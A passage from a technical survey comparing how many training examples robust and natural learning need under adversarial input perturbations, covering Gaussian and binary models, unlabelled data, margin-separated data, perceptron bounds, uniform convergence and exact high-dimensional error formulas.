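|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 16,000 | 36,000 | 2.5% |
| 1 million | 114,000 | 216,000 | 0.8% |
| 100 million | 1.04 million | 1.89 million | 0.25% |

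The bound's constants are far too large in every row, but its growth with d is nearly right at ε = 1/4, where the bound grows like √d and the true robust sample size grows like √d/log d. For natural learning, one example is enough in any dimension, so the bound is too large by a factor that grows like √d. The bound is also too large for robust learning against weak attacks, because it stays at order √d while the true requirement falls with ε², down to a single example at ε = d^(−1/4)/4.

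The predicted ratio is therefore far too low. At d = 100 million, an attack raises the bound on the number of examples by a factor of about 1.8, nearly all of it because the margin is smaller. The number actually needed rises by a factor of 37 for the best learner and 117 for averaging. The VC bound for halfspaces also fails to predict this increase, since it is of order d with or without an attack.

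In discussing margin theory, Schmidt and colleagues noted that the standard margin bound already overestimates how many examples natural learning needs, and so hides the difference between natural and robust learning. They gave the bound as d^(1/4) examples, but d^(1/4) is the ratio of the input's norm to the margin, and the bound depends on the square of that ratio, √d.

A sharper estimate of the complexity would not help, because uniform convergence really does fail below order √d examples. Let u be the unit vector in the direction of the summed noise of the training examples yᵢxᵢ, and consider

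w = (u − θ/√d) / 2.

On a training example, the part with u contributes about σ√(d/n)/2 to the score, because u contains some of that example's own noise. The other part contributes about −√d/2. With n = σ²/9 the total is √d, the same as for the ideal classifier. The classifier makes no training errors even under the attack, because its ℓ1 norm is at most about 0.71√d and the attack lowers its training scores less than it lowers the ideal classifier's. On a new example, u contributes almost nothing, so the score is about −√d/2 and the classifier is nearly always wrong.

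At d = 100 million, such a classifier exists for up to 277 examples, although one example is enough to learn the natural task. A rule that picks an arbitrary classifier without training errors could return this one, but averaging never does. An arbitrary empirical risk minimizer therefore needs order √d examples in both tasks, and the bound is too high only for a well-chosen learner on the natural task.

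### Why distribution-free results find no extra cost

The distribution-free rate of Hanneke and Shaeiri is the same with and without an attack, up to constants. Montasser (2026) obtained it slightly earlier for realizable problems, in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*. Hanneke and Shaeiri call this equality particularly striking in view of the Gaussian result. As with the VC bound for halfspaces, the two results are compatible because rates that are equal in the worst case can differ by almost any factor on a particular distribution.

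Natural learning of halfspaces with almost no unavoidable error requires on the order of d/α examples for the worst distribution. The Gaussian model requires one example without the attack and on the order of √d/log d with it, which is still far below the worst case.

The guarantee of Hanneke and Shaeiri contains a term that vanishes with the best achievable robust risk, which is practically zero in the Gaussian model. This leaves an excess risk of order d/n. For d = 1 million and a target excess risk of α = 0.01, the guarantee therefore requires about 100 million examples, times a constant. Learning in the Gaussian model takes one example without an attack and eight with an attack. Even a millionfold increase would not contradict the theorem.

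Dobriban and colleagues describe distribution-free results as more conservative than those for Gaussian data. This is true of the sample sizes, but the distribution-free ratio of 1 is too optimistic for two Gaussian classes.

### Binary inputs and thresholding

The Gaussian result applies to all learners, whatever type of classifier they produce, but for binary data the type of classifier can matter a great deal. Schmidt and colleagues showed this with a second model, in which the coordinates of x and θ are all ±1. Each coordinate of x independently equals the corresponding coordinate of yθ with probability 1/2 + τ. They take τ = c·d^(−1/4), and if c is large enough, one example is again sufficient for a natural risk of 1%.

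For d = 10,000 and τ = 0.1, each coordinate agrees with the label's pattern 60% of the time. The classifier w = yx from one example gives new inputs an average score of 4τ²d = 400 with a standard deviation of about 100, so its natural risk is around 0.003%. Every weight is ±1, so the ℓ1 norm of w is 10,000 and an ℓ∞ attack with ε = 0.05 lowers every score by 500. This raises the risk to about 84%.

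Even the ideal weight vector θ fails once ε exceeds 2τ, because its average score is 2τd and an attack lowers that score by εd. More examples therefore cannot make a linear classifier robust at larger radii. Schmidt and colleagues prove that beyond ε = 3τ every linear classifier has a robust risk of at least 1/6. For smaller radii they prove that a linear learner does little better than guessing with fewer than about ε²d/log d examples. Here ε is at most of order d^(−1/4), so the requirement is of order √d/log d at the largest radii that linear classifiers can withstand, even though the factor of d suggests a stronger dependence than in the Gaussian model.

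A simple nonlinear step makes the one-example classifier above robust without more training examples. The step replaces each coordinate of the attacked input with +1 if it is at least zero and with −1 otherwise. If ε < 1, the adversary cannot change the sign of any coordinate, so this step restores the original input exactly. The classifier therefore keeps its risk of 0.003% for every attack radius below 1, which is twenty times the radius at which it failed without the step.

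Inputs have length √d and the best linear score is about 2τ√d, so the Rademacher bound for natural learning is of order 1/τ² samples, which is again order √d. An attack with ε = τ halves the margin, which multiplies the bound by about four. As in the Gaussian model, the bound grows at roughly the right rate for robust linear learning but is much too large for natural learning.

If we apply the bound to linear classifiers that threshold their input first, the robust and natural losses are equal on every example, and so are the complexities. The bound then correctly predicts a ratio of 1, although it still gives a sample size of order √d for both tasks when one example is enough. Uniform convergence thus gives the right comparison once we have chosen the right class, but it doesn't show that leaving the linear class was worthwhile.

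Schmidt and colleagues tested the idea on MNIST, whose pixels are nearly all black or white. They replaced the first layer of a convolutional network with two fixed thresholding filters and trained the network on subsets of various sizes. It reached good robust accuracy with significantly fewer images than the standard network, and at ε = 0.1 it came close to the best results of the time. The same change made no significant difference on CIFAR-10, where pixels take many intermediate values. These results agree with the model and suggest that the robust gap on MNIST is small partly because the images are nearly binary.

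They also varied the sample size on SVHN, a dataset of more than 600,000 photographed house numbers. Natural accuracy levelled off with far fewer images than robust accuracy did. This is closer to the Gaussian model than to the binary one, but the result is for particular networks and doesn't establish how many images the best learner would need.

### Replacing labelled examples with unlabelled ones

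The extra examples in the Gaussian model serve to locate θ more precisely, and inputs without labels also contain information about θ. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, showed that they are enough. Their version of the model keeps ‖θ‖₂ = √d but sets σ² = √(d·n₀), so that n₀ labelled examples give a natural risk of at most 1/3. With labelled data alone, the averaged classifier reaches a robust risk of 0.1% from

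n₀ · 4ε²√(d/n₀) examples.

Their alternative is self-training. The learner averages the n₀ labelled examples, uses the resulting classifier to guess labels for a large set of unlabelled inputs, and then averages those inputs with the guessed labels. The final classifier reaches the same robust risk from n₀ labels and

n₀ · 288ε²√(d/n₀) unlabelled inputs.

It needs 72 times as many inputs as the labelled method but far fewer labels. For d = 100 million, n₀ = 100 and ε = 1/4, the formulas give 25,000 labelled examples, or 100 labelled examples and 1.8 million unlabelled inputs. (Both results require ε²√(d/n₀), which is 62.5 here, to exceed a constant that the theorems do not specify.)

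The method works even when many guesses are wrong. Each correct guess adds θ to the sum and each wrong one subtracts it, so the average still points along θ as long as most guesses are correct. Carmon and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the coefficient of θ in the average is at least one sixth, while the noise shrinks as the number of inputs grows. Irrelevant inputs do more harm. If half of the unlabelled inputs are pure noise, the learner needs twice as many relevant inputs, and therefore four times as many inputs in total.

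Two other papers from the same year reached similar conclusions. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) proves that the number of unlabelled inputs needed can match the number of labelled examples in Schmidt and colleagues' result, up to constant factors. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (2019) gives a learner that needs only one label. The learner estimates the line through θ and −θ from unlabelled inputs, then uses the label to decide which end is positive.

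Carmon and colleagues also tried self-training on images. They added 500,000 unlabelled images to CIFAR-10, which a classifier selected from the much larger collection that CIFAR-10 was drawn from. Robust accuracy at ε = 8/255 was 62.5% under their strongest attack, compared with 55.4% for the same kind of training without the extra images. Natural accuracy rose from 84.9% to 89.7%. The added images are real, unlike the synthetic ones in more recent work, so the experiment is closer to the larger sample in the theory. The robust loss was essential, because ordinary self-training on the same images gave a robust accuracy of 0%.

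SVHN allows a cleaner comparison because its 531,000 extra images come with labels. Carmon and colleagues replaced these labels with the predictions of a classifier trained on the other 73,000 images. Robust accuracy rose by 4 to 10 points. Restoring the true labels added at most one more point, so nearly all of the benefit came from the inputs.

In the Gaussian model, self-training works because the two clouds are far apart and a rough classifier already labels most inputs correctly. A distribution-free result cannot assume either, but *A Characterization of Semi-Supervised Adversarially Robust PAC Learnability* (Attias, Hanneke and Mansour, 2022) shows that unlabelled data still help. If the learner has as many unlabelled inputs as a fully supervised method would need labelled examples, it can need arbitrarily fewer labels than that method. In ordinary, non-robust distribution-free learning,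 unlabelled data allow no such reduction.

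## Classes separated by a margin

Two Gaussian clouds always overlap a little, so even the best classifier for them makes some robust errors. *Sample Complexity of Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (Bhattacharjee, Jha and Chaudhuri, 2021) studies data with no overlap. It calls a distribution linearly r-separable if some hyperplane separates the two classes and lies at least r from every input, measured in the norm of the attack. When r is at least the attack radius ε, some linear classifier has zero robust risk (apart from ties at distance exactly ε). The number of examples needed to find such a classifier depends on the slack, the amount by which r exceeds ε.

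Image datasets are separated in a weaker sense. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) measured the ℓ∞ distance from each training image to the nearest image of another class. Apart from a few very noisy examples, it was at least 0.737 on MNIST and 0.212 on CIFAR-10, about seven times the usual attack radii of 0.1 and 0.031. A robust classifier that fits these images therefore exists, but it need not be linear.

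### No slack

As in the earlier example of two intervals on a line, if r = ε and the classes are only 2ε apart, just one hyperplane separates them robustly, because it must stay at least ε away from both.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues turn this into a lower bound using a distribution on d parallel line segments in d dimensions. The inputs at the start of each segment have label −1 and those at the end have label +1, with an empty gap between them. The centres of the d gaps lie on one hyperplane. For ℓ2 attacks, each segment has length 4.5ε, and each gap is slightly longer than 2ε and nearly perpendicular to the hyperplane.

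An accurate hyperplane can cross a segment anywhere in its gap, but a robust one must cross at the centre. If it crosses slightly to one side, it comes within ε of some inputs at that end of the gap. The robust risk is at least half the average distance between the crossing and the centre, measured as a fraction of the segment's length. With n examples, each segment receives about n/d, and the distance from the gap to the nearest example is typically of order d/n of the segment's length. The learner cannot locate the centre more precisely than this, so its expected robust risk is of order d/n. Reaching a robust risk of α therefore requires on the order of d/α examples.

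The number of examples needed for natural learning on the same data does not depend on d. For ℓ2 attacks, the diameter of the data is about 7.8ε and the margin, the distance from the data to the separating hyperplane, is about ε. The maximum-margin classifier (the hard-margin support vector machine) picks the separating hyperplane farthest from the training inputs. By a bound from 1974, which *Stable Sample Compression Schemes* (2020) restates and sharpens, its expected natural risk is of order (diameter/margin)²/n, and here the ratio is a constant. The attack thus increases the number of examples needed by a factor of order d. In the Gaussian results of Dan and colleagues, the increase comes from a higher optimal risk under attack, but here the optimal risk is zero with and without the attack.

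The theorem is stated for every learner and every n, but the proof assumes that the learner outputs a linear classifier. The proof also lets the gap centres vary only within a range of order 1/d³ of a segment for ℓ2 attacks, so it gives the rate d/n only once n is around d⁴. For d = 100, that means about 100 million examples and a target α of around one in a million.

For ℓ2 attacks, a simpler example avoids both restrictions. There are d − 1 possible inputs. The i-th input has yᵢε in its first coordinate, a small number s in coordinate i + 1, and zeros elsewhere. The labels yᵢ are coin flips that the learner does not know in advance. Natural learning takes a single example (x, y), because the weight vector w = yx classifies every input correctly.

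The adversary can set the first coordinate to zero, which uses up exactly ε. This leaves a vector with s in coordinate i + 1, whatever the label was. A robust classifier has to give this vector the label yᵢ, but if the i-th input was not in the training set, any learner gets it right only half the time. A robust linear classifier does exist. If it has weight 1 on the first coordinate and ηyᵢ on coordinate i + 1, its attacked score is

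ε + sη − ε√(1 + (d − 1)η²),

which is positive when η is small enough.

This gives a sample size if one input has probability 1 − 8α and the others share the remaining 8α equally. With α = 0.01 and d = 1,002, there are a thousand of these rare inputs. After 12,500 examples, a learner has still not seen about 37% of them, and its expected robust risk is 0.08 × 0.37 / 2, or about 1.5%. In general, reaching the target risk α takes more than about d/(8α) examples. Ghazi, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Robust and Private Learning of Halfspaces*, make the same point for proper learners, that robust learning without slack is as hard as learning an arbitrary halfspace.

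It is also no harder than that, up to constants. Given n + 1 examples, at most d + 1 of them, the essential support vectors, determine the maximum-margin hyperplane. Removing any other example leaves the hyperplane unchanged, and the removed example is still more than ε away from it. Each of the n + 1 examples is equally likely to be the one left out, so the expected robust risk after n examples is at most (d + 1)/(n + 1). For natural learning, *Proper Learning, Helly Number, and an Optimal SVM Bound* (2020) proved that the maximum-margin classifier also has optimal sample complexity when the guarantee must hold with high probability.

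### Positive slack

Now let r = ε + γ with γ > 0. Assume an ℓ2 attack, inputs of norm at most R, and a separating hyperplane through the origin with unit normal vector u, so that y⟨u, x⟩ ≥ ε + γ for every input.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues combine adversarial training with the perceptron. Their algorithm starts at w = 0 and goes through the training examples one at a time. For each example, it computes the worst perturbed version, x′ = x − yεw/‖w‖₂. If y⟨w, x′⟩ ≤ 0, the current classifier makes a robust error, and the algorithm adds yx′ to w. Otherwise it leaves w unchanged.

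The attacked inputs have norm at most R + ε. They also satisfy y⟨u, x′⟩ ≥ γ, because the attack lowers the score of u by at most ε. (Charles, Wright and colleagues (2019), in *Convergence and Margin of Adversarial Training on Separable Data*, start from the same observation.) Each update therefore raises ⟨u, w⟩ by at least γ, and after t updates

⟨u, w⟩ ≥ tγ.

An update changes ‖w‖₂² by 2y⟨w, x′⟩ + ‖x′‖₂². The first term is at most zero, since the algorithm updates only on errors, so after t updates

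‖w‖₂ ≤ √t · (R + ε).

Since u has length 1, ⟨u, w⟩ cannot exceed ‖w‖₂. Hence tγ ≤ √t(R + ε), and the number of updates is at most

(R + ε)²/γ².

The dimension does not appear. To turn this count into a risk, imagine running the algorithm on n + 1 examples. It updates on example t + 1 exactly when the classifier learned from the first t examples makes a robust error on this new one. The expected robust risks of the n + 1 successive classifiers therefore add up to at most (R + ε)²/γ². If the learner stops after a random number of examples between 0 and n, its expected robust risk is at most

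(R + ε)² / (γ²(n + 1)).

(A hyperplane that misses the origin costs only a constant factor. The algorithm shifts the data and adds a constant coordinate that the adversary cannot change.)

The natural bound comes from the ordinary perceptron, which makes at most R²/(ε + γ)² updates, or 100/(1 + γ)² for R = 10 and ε = 1.

| Slack γ | Robust updates, at most | Examples for 1% robust risk | Examples for 1% natural risk |
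|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 121 | 12,100 | 2,500 |
| 0.1 | 12,100 | 1.21 million | 8,300 |
| 0.01 | 1.21 million | 121 million | 9,800 |

Dividing the slack γ by ten multiplies the robust bound by a hundred. The natural bound hardly changes once γ is small, because it depends on the whole distance ε + γ.

The bound based on support vectors limits this increase. For d = 784, it guarantees an expected robust risk of at most 1% with 78,500 examples, no matter how small the slack is. The perceptron bound is better only when γ is above about 0.39.

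The table gives upper bounds, so it does not prove that small slack requires more examples. But the bounds have the correct rate when the slack is a fixed share of the separation. Ghazi and colleagues consider inputs in the unit ball with separation r and an attack radius of 0.9r. For a fixed target α and a large enough dimension, natural and robust learning both need on the order of 1/r² examples. In the worst case, robust learning therefore needs at most a constant factor more examples than natural learning, although under the perceptron bounds this factor could be 100 or more.

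How the algorithm uses the attacked examples also matters. Charles and colleagues studied a version of adversarial training that adds attacked examples to the training set in each round, then picks an arbitrary hyperplane that separates all the examples collected so far. Even with two original examples, the number of rounds needed to reach a given margin can be exponential in d. If the algorithm instead takes gradient steps on the logistic loss, the number is polynomial in 1/γ.

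Slack is useful for other classes of classifiers too. Bhattacharjee, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Empirical Risk Minimization with Tolerance*, compare the learner with the best classifier under a slightly stronger attack. For classes with sufficiently smooth decision boundaries, the number of examples a variant of robust ERM needs then grows with the product of V and d, but only logarithmically with 1/γ. Montasser's improper learner needs no slack, and its sample size of order V/α does not depend separately on the input dimension. For halfspaces, this is again of order d/α, and a large slack allows the perceptron to use fewer examples than that.

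### Other attack norms

The lower bound of order d/α holds for every ℓp attack with p > 1, including ℓ∞. The perceptron bound also holds for all of these attacks, with R + ε replaced by the largest ℓ2 norm of any attacked input and γ replaced by the ℓ2 distance from the hyperplane to the nearest attacked input.

An ℓ∞ perturbation of radius ε can have an ℓ2 norm of ε√d, so the bound can again depend on the dimension through R. As with the norm-based bounds, this is harmless if every feature is ±1, because R is then √d and the attack multiplies R² by at most (1 + ε)². For the sparse inputs discussed earlier, with R = 10, a million features and ε = 0.1, the attack can raise the largest squared norm from 100 to 10,120, which makes the bound about 101 times as large for the same γ.

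Measuring both the inputs and the slack in the norm of the attack can give a better bound. For inputs of ℓp norm at most 1 and slack γ in ℓp distance, the online learners that Diakonikolas and colleagues use make on the order of (p − 1)/γ² mistakes for finite p ≥ 2, and (log d)/γ² for ℓ∞. If every feature is ±1, one feature equals the label and the rest are noise, then the slack is the same in ℓ2 and ℓ∞. The perceptron bound is then d(1 + ε)²/γ², while the bound for the ℓ∞ learner is on the order of (log d)/γ².

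### Predictions from VC dimension and margins

In the realizable case, the VC bound on the sample size for halfspaces is of order d/α up to a logarithm, with or without an attack. Without slack, this is the right order for robust learning in the worst case but far too large for natural learning. The bound therefore predicts a ratio of 1 between the robust and natural sample sizes, although the true ratio can be of order d. With enough slack, the bound is too large for both tasks.

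*Bridging the Gap* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2024) summarizes the norm-based bound for ℓ2 attacks as a complexity of order W(R + ε)/√n. For unit weight vectors and a ramp loss of width γ, this gives a sample size on the order of (R + ε)²/(γ²α²). The dependence on the slack is the same as for the perceptron, but α is squared. For R = 10, ε = γ = 1 and α = 0.01, the complexity term of the earlier bound requires 4.4 million examples, compared with 12,100 for the perceptron.

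Most of this difference disappears if we use a bound designed for classifiers without training errors. Larsen and Schalburg (2025), in *Tight Generalization Bounds for Large-Margin Halfspaces*, proved a bound on natural risk that holds for all halfspaces at once. If a halfspace with a unit weight vector has margin at least γ on the whole training set, its natural risk is, with high probability, at most of order

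(R²/(γ²n)) · log(eγ²n/R²),

plus a term of order log(e/δ)/n for the confidence level.

The theorem extends to robust risk under ℓ2 attacks. For a unit vector w, the attack lowers every score by exactly ε. Adding a feature equal to −yε/κ, with weight κ, has the same effect without an adversary. The feature can depend on the label because the theorem allows any distribution. Choosing κ² = ε/R and rescaling the weights to length 1 replaces R/γ with (R + ε)/γ, the same ratio as in the perceptron bound. Uniform convergence therefore explains the dimension-free result, apart from a logarithm. A lower bound that Larsen and Schalburg quote shows that any guarantee covering all large-margin halfspaces must include this logarithm, even for natural risk. The perceptron bound avoids it because it covers only the classifiers the perceptron produces.

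As γ approaches zero, the robust margin bound diverges, leaving only the dimension-dependent bound of order d/α. The natural margin bound stays finite, at about R²/(ε²α), because the data still have margin ε. If R/ε is constant, the ratio of the d/α bound to the natural bound is of order d, up to logarithms, which agrees with the theorem of Bhattacharjee and colleagues. Uniform convergence accounts for the difference between robust and natural learning here, but only if we use the margin bound for the natural task and the VC bound for the robust one.

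## Linear models with about as many parameters as examples

A bound that covers every classifier in a class can be large because of classifiers that no sensible learner would return. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, constructed a linear example in which the bound stays large even when it covers only the classifiers that the learner does return.

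### The example of Nagarajan and Kolter

Each input has a few signal coordinates and N noise coordinates, where N is much larger than the number of examples n. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The signal part is 2yu, where u is a fixed vector of length 1/√n. The noise part is normal with variance 32/N in each coordinate, so its squared length is close to 32. The learner starts at w = 0 and takes one gradient step on each training example to raise y⟨w, x⟩. This gives w = Σ yᵢxᵢ, which is n times the averaged classifier from the section on Gaussian classes.

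The signal part of w is 2nu, which adds 4 to the score of every example. The noise part of w is the sum of all the training noise. This sum includes each training example's own noise, which adds about 32 to that example's score. It is nearly orthogonal to the noise in a new example, so it adds almost nothing to the new example's score.

| Input | From the signal | From the noise | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
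| Training example | 4 | 32 | 36 |
| New example | 4 | about 0 | 4 |
| Training example with its noise reversed | 4 | −32 | −28 |

On a new example, the noise contribution has a standard deviation of 32√(n/N). The theorem assumes that N is at least 1,152 n log(6n/δ), or about 13.5 million for n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, so the model has far more parameters than training examples. At that N the standard deviation is 0.28, so a score near 4 is practically always positive and the natural risk is close to zero.

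The last row of the table implies that uniform convergence cannot give a useful bound. Let S be a training set, and let S′ be the same set with the noise reversed in every example. The noise is symmetric, so S′ is as likely a sample as S. Uniform convergence lets us discard a set of unlucky samples with total probability δ, but the bound must then hold for every remaining sample paired with every classifier learned from a remaining sample. Four bad events each have probability at most δ: S is discarded, S′ is discarded, the classifier learned from S has a high natural risk, and that classifier classifies some example in S′ correctly. If δ is below 1/4, some S therefore avoids all four. The classifier learned from this S has a natural risk near 0 but an empirical risk of 1 on S′, so even the tightest uniform bound is close to 1.

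This argument applies only to two-sided bounds. On S′ the empirical risk is far above the true risk, whereas a generalization guarantee only has to rule out the opposite. A one-sided bound over the learned classifiers would be very tight here, because they all have natural risk near zero, although assuming this to prove the bound would be circular. Nagarajan and Kolter acknowledge that their theorem does not apply to one-sided bounds, but they argue that the existing techniques are all two-sided. They also leave open whether uniform convergence works for gradient descent with explicit regularization, and Nagarajan's thesis, *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021), repeats this disclaimer.

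### The same classifier under attack

Nagarajan and Kolter consider only natural risk, but their parameters also determine how robust the classifier is. The signal part of w has length 2√n and the noise part has length √(32n), so w has length 6√n. Dividing the scores by this length gives the ℓ2 distances to the decision boundary.

| Classifier and inputs | Distance to the boundary | For n = 10,000 |
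|---|---|---|
| Learned classifier, training examples | 6/√n | 0.06 |
| Learned classifier, new examples | 0.67/√n | 0.0067 |
| Best classifier, new examples | 2/√n | 0.02 |

The best classifier uses u as its weight vector and ignores the noise. It is robust up to a radius of 2/√n, and no classifier can be robust beyond that because an attack of that size erases the signal. The learned classifier fails at a third of this radius.

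At any radius between 0.67/√n and 6/√n, the learned classifier makes no robust errors on the training set but makes them on nearly every new input. Its robust generalization gap is therefore close to 1. A uniform bound near 1 is uninformative about the classifier's natural risk but accurate for its robust risk at these radii.

Adversarial training would not help, at least with this loss. An ℓ2 attack lowers every score by ε‖w‖₂, so among all weight vectors of a given length, the one in the direction of Σ yᵢxᵢ still has the highest total score. More examples do help. If we fix the distribution for n = 1,000 and N = 13.5 million and vary only the sample size, the learner needs about 26 examples for a natural risk of 1%, about 2,700 to be robust at half of the best radius, and 34,000 to be robust at 90% of it.

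### Uniform convergence over good fits only

Nagarajan and Kolter's argument evaluates a classifier on a sample that it gets completely wrong. We can block this argument by considering, for each sample, only the predictors that fit it exactly, which are called interpolators. Zhou and colleagues suggested this in 2020, and Koehler, Zhou and colleagues (2021) proved in *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators* that it works for linear regression with Gaussian data.

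Their labels are y = ⟨w*, x⟩ plus noise with standard deviation σ. With high probability, every w that fits the training data exactly and has ‖w‖₂ ≤ B satisfies

expected squared error ≤ (1 + small term) · B² · E‖x‖₂² / n.

In suitable high-dimensional settings, the interpolator with the smallest norm has a norm of at most about ‖w*‖₂ + σ√(n / E‖x‖₂²). Using this value for B turns the bound into

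(σ + ‖w*‖₂ √(E‖x‖₂² / n))².

If the second term in the brackets vanishes, the bound approaches σ², the error no predictor can avoid. The interpolator then predicts almost optimally even though it has fitted all the noise in the training labels, an effect known as benign overfitting. A few strong features would keep that second term from vanishing, so the full theorem treats them separately.

This works only if the constant in front of B² is exactly 1. An older bound of the same form, with a larger constant and extra logarithmic factors, is too loose to show that the error approaches σ². The norm must also be nearly minimal, since an interpolator with a norm 10% above the minimum has a 21% higher bound on its error. Bartlett and Long had proved that no tight bound on the excess risk can depend only on the learned predictor and the sample size. Koehler and colleagues answer that bounds of that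 type cannot account for the training error being zero.

Constants matter just as much in the classification example. As with the two Gaussian classes, a classifier without training errors can be wrong on nearly every new example. Reversing the signal part of the learned w produces such a classifier, with the same length as w, but lowers the training scores from 36 to 28 and the margin from 6/√n, the largest possible, to 4.7/√n. Noise alone cannot produce a margin above √(32/n), or about 5.66/√n, so any classifier with a larger margin must give the signal a positive weight. For n = 1,000 and N = 13.5 million, every classifier with at least 97% of the largest margin has a natural risk below 0.01%. Uniform convergence can therefore explain the low natural risk, but only over classifiers whose margins are within a few percent of the largest.

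### What an exact formula delivers

Another approach is to calculate the error instead of bounding it. If n and d grow in proportion and the inputs are Gaussian, the errors of many trained linear models converge to fixed numbers, which we can compute without training a model.

The averaged classifier can be analyzed without special tools. Let x have independent standard normal coordinates, and let y be the sign of ⟨θ, x⟩ for an unknown unit vector θ. The average of the vectors yᵢxᵢ has a component of √(2/π) ≈ 0.8 along θ and random components of total length √(d/n) in the other directions. These two lengths determine the angle between the learned weights and θ, and the natural error is this angle divided by 180°. The robust error adds the probability that an input is on the correct side of the boundary but close enough for the attack to move it across, which Tanner and colleagues, introduced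 below, call the boundary error. For an ℓ2 attack with ε = 0.5, the results are as follows.

| n/d | Natural error | Boundary error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28.6% | 22.1% | 50.7% |
| 10 | 12.0% | 27.5% | 39.5% |
| 100 | 4.0% | 34.3% | 38.3% |
| Limit | 0% | 38.3% | 38.3% |

Even the true θ has a robust error of 38.3%, because that share of inputs lies within 0.5 of its boundary. At n = 10d, the learned classifier's natural error is 12 points above the best natural error, but its robust error is only 1.2 points above the best robust error. Robust learning is the easier task here, unlike in the model of Schmidt and colleagues, because a slightly tilted boundary causes natural errors mainly on inputs near the true boundary, where even the true θ makes robust errors.

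The margin bound says nothing in the first row. For unit weight vectors, the Rademacher complexity is about √(d/n), which enters the bound with a factor of 2/γ. The ramp loss of an example is at least 1 minus its positive score divided by γ, and no unit vector has training scores that average more than about √(2/π) + √(d/n) in size. The bound is therefore at least

1 + (√(d/n) − √(2/π)) / γ.

This bound exceeds 1 for every linear classifier and every γ until n reaches (π/2)d, or about 1.57 examples per parameter. An attack only makes the bound larger.

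### Regression

For models that come out of an optimization problem, it takes more work to find these angles and lengths. Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani (2020), in *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression*, did this for squared loss and ℓ2 attacks. The label is y = ⟨θ₀, x⟩ plus noise, and the adversary can add ε‖θ‖₂ to the absolute error of any prediction. If E is the natural squared error of a predictor θ, its robust error is

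E + 2√(2/π) · ε‖θ‖₂ √E + ε²‖θ‖₂².

The robust error thus depends on θ only through its distance from θ₀ (which determines E) and its length. To find these two quantities, Javanmard and colleagues use the convex Gaussian minimax theorem, which replaces the n × d matrix of random inputs with two random vectors, one with n entries and one with d, without changing the limit of the solution. The remaining problem has five unknown numbers. Its predictions closely match simulations with 1,000 parameters.

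With unlimited data, the best robust predictor is θ₀ shrunk toward zero. When ‖θ₀‖₂ = 1, the noise level is 1 and ε = 0.5, the true θ₀ has a natural error of 1 and a robust error of 2.05. Multiplying it by 0.52 raises the natural error to 1.23 and lowers the robust error to its minimum, 1.76. More data cannot remove this trade-off between natural and robust error, but adversarial training approaches the best achievable trade-offs as n/d grows.

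Natural and robust accuracy conflict less when there are fewer examples than parameters. Moderate adversarial training then lowers the natural error too, because it limits how much noise the model fits. With ten examples per parameter (n = 10d), adversarial training soon starts to raise the natural error. Javanmard and colleagues also find double descent, in which the natural error rises to a peak and falls again as the number of parameters grows. For small ε, the peak is at about one parameter per example. Stronger attacks during training move the peak to more parameters per example.

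### Classification with several types of features

*A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training* (Tanner, Vilucchio and colleagues, 2024) derives exact errors for robust classification with a convex loss and an ℓ2 penalty. Its formula for the robust error generalizes the calculation for the averaged classifier, and the quantities in the formula come from a system of eight equations.

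They proved that if all features are of the same type, adversarial training loses its benefit as data accumulate. The difference in robust error between adversarial and ordinary training shrinks at least as fast as d/n, because both kinds of training have the same target θ when every direction is equally easy to attack. This result fits the table above, where a classifier trained without attacks has the lowest robust error.

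The result changes when there are two types of features, one more robust than the other. Protecting the less robust features during training lowers the boundary error but raises the natural error. If the attack is weak enough, the boundary error falls by more than the natural error rises. But if the adversary mainly attacks directions that are irrelevant to the label, strong enough adversarial training brings the boundary error to zero without reducing accuracy.

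Part of the robust error in these models comes from attacks that move an input across the true boundary, making its original label wrong. Such attacks account for all of the unavoidable 38.3% in the table. *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* (2025) gives closed-form limits that count only attacks that preserve the true label. The relevant length is then the length of the learned weights' component orthogonal to the true weights, which shrinks to zero as the classifier improves. *Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions* (2026) extends the analysis from the endpoint of training to its path by deriving exact dynamics for stochastic gradient descent.

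### How well the bounds rank regularizers

Vilucchio, Tsilivis and colleagues (2024), in *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training*, used exact errors to study which norm to penalize. Their learner minimizes the robust logistic loss plus λΣ|wⱼ|^r, with the best λ chosen for each setting. The features are standard normal. For ℓ∞ attacks, the radius shrinks like 1/√d, because a fixed radius would defeat any classifier that spreads its weight over all features.

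At a radius of 0.2/√d, the ℓ1 penalty gives a lower robust error than ℓ2 or ℓ3 when there are few examples per parameter, because only ℓ1's boundary error goes to zero as n/d goes to zero. This is a modest gain, since the natural error approaches 50% at the same time. ℓ1 has an advantage over ℓ2 only when attacks are strong and data is scarce.

The same paper derives Rademacher bounds for these classes and uses them to explain the exact results. It describes the bounds as only "qualitatively" useful and considers how they rank regularizers, not their numerical values. In one test, the adversary can change half of the features more easily than the other half, and the bound implies that weights on the vulnerable half should be penalized more heavily. Doing so does reduce the exact error, and the benefit grows with ε.

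The bounds do less well for ℓ∞ attacks. At n = d, the exact errors show that the best exponent r moves smoothly from 2 to 1 as the attack radius grows. Vilucchio and colleagues know of no other theory that captures this change.

The bounds favour ℓ1 only if we consider the attack term alone. Suppose that d = 1,000, the true weights are independent standard normal variables, and each class is just large enough to contain them. The two terms of the bound from the section on bounded weights are then as follows, in units of d/√n.

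| Penalty | Natural term | Attack term |
|---|---|---|
| r = 2 | 1.00 | 0.40ε |
| r = 1.5 | 1.06 | 0.36ε |
| r = 1 | 2.7 | 0.32ε |

A radius of 0.2/√d is about 0.006 here, so the attack terms are negligible and the full bound ranks ℓ2 first. The bound would rank ℓ1 above ℓ2 only if ε exceeded 20, which is 20 times the size of a typical feature. But ℓ1 has the lower exact error at radii thousands of times smaller than that.

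### When an exact fit does harm

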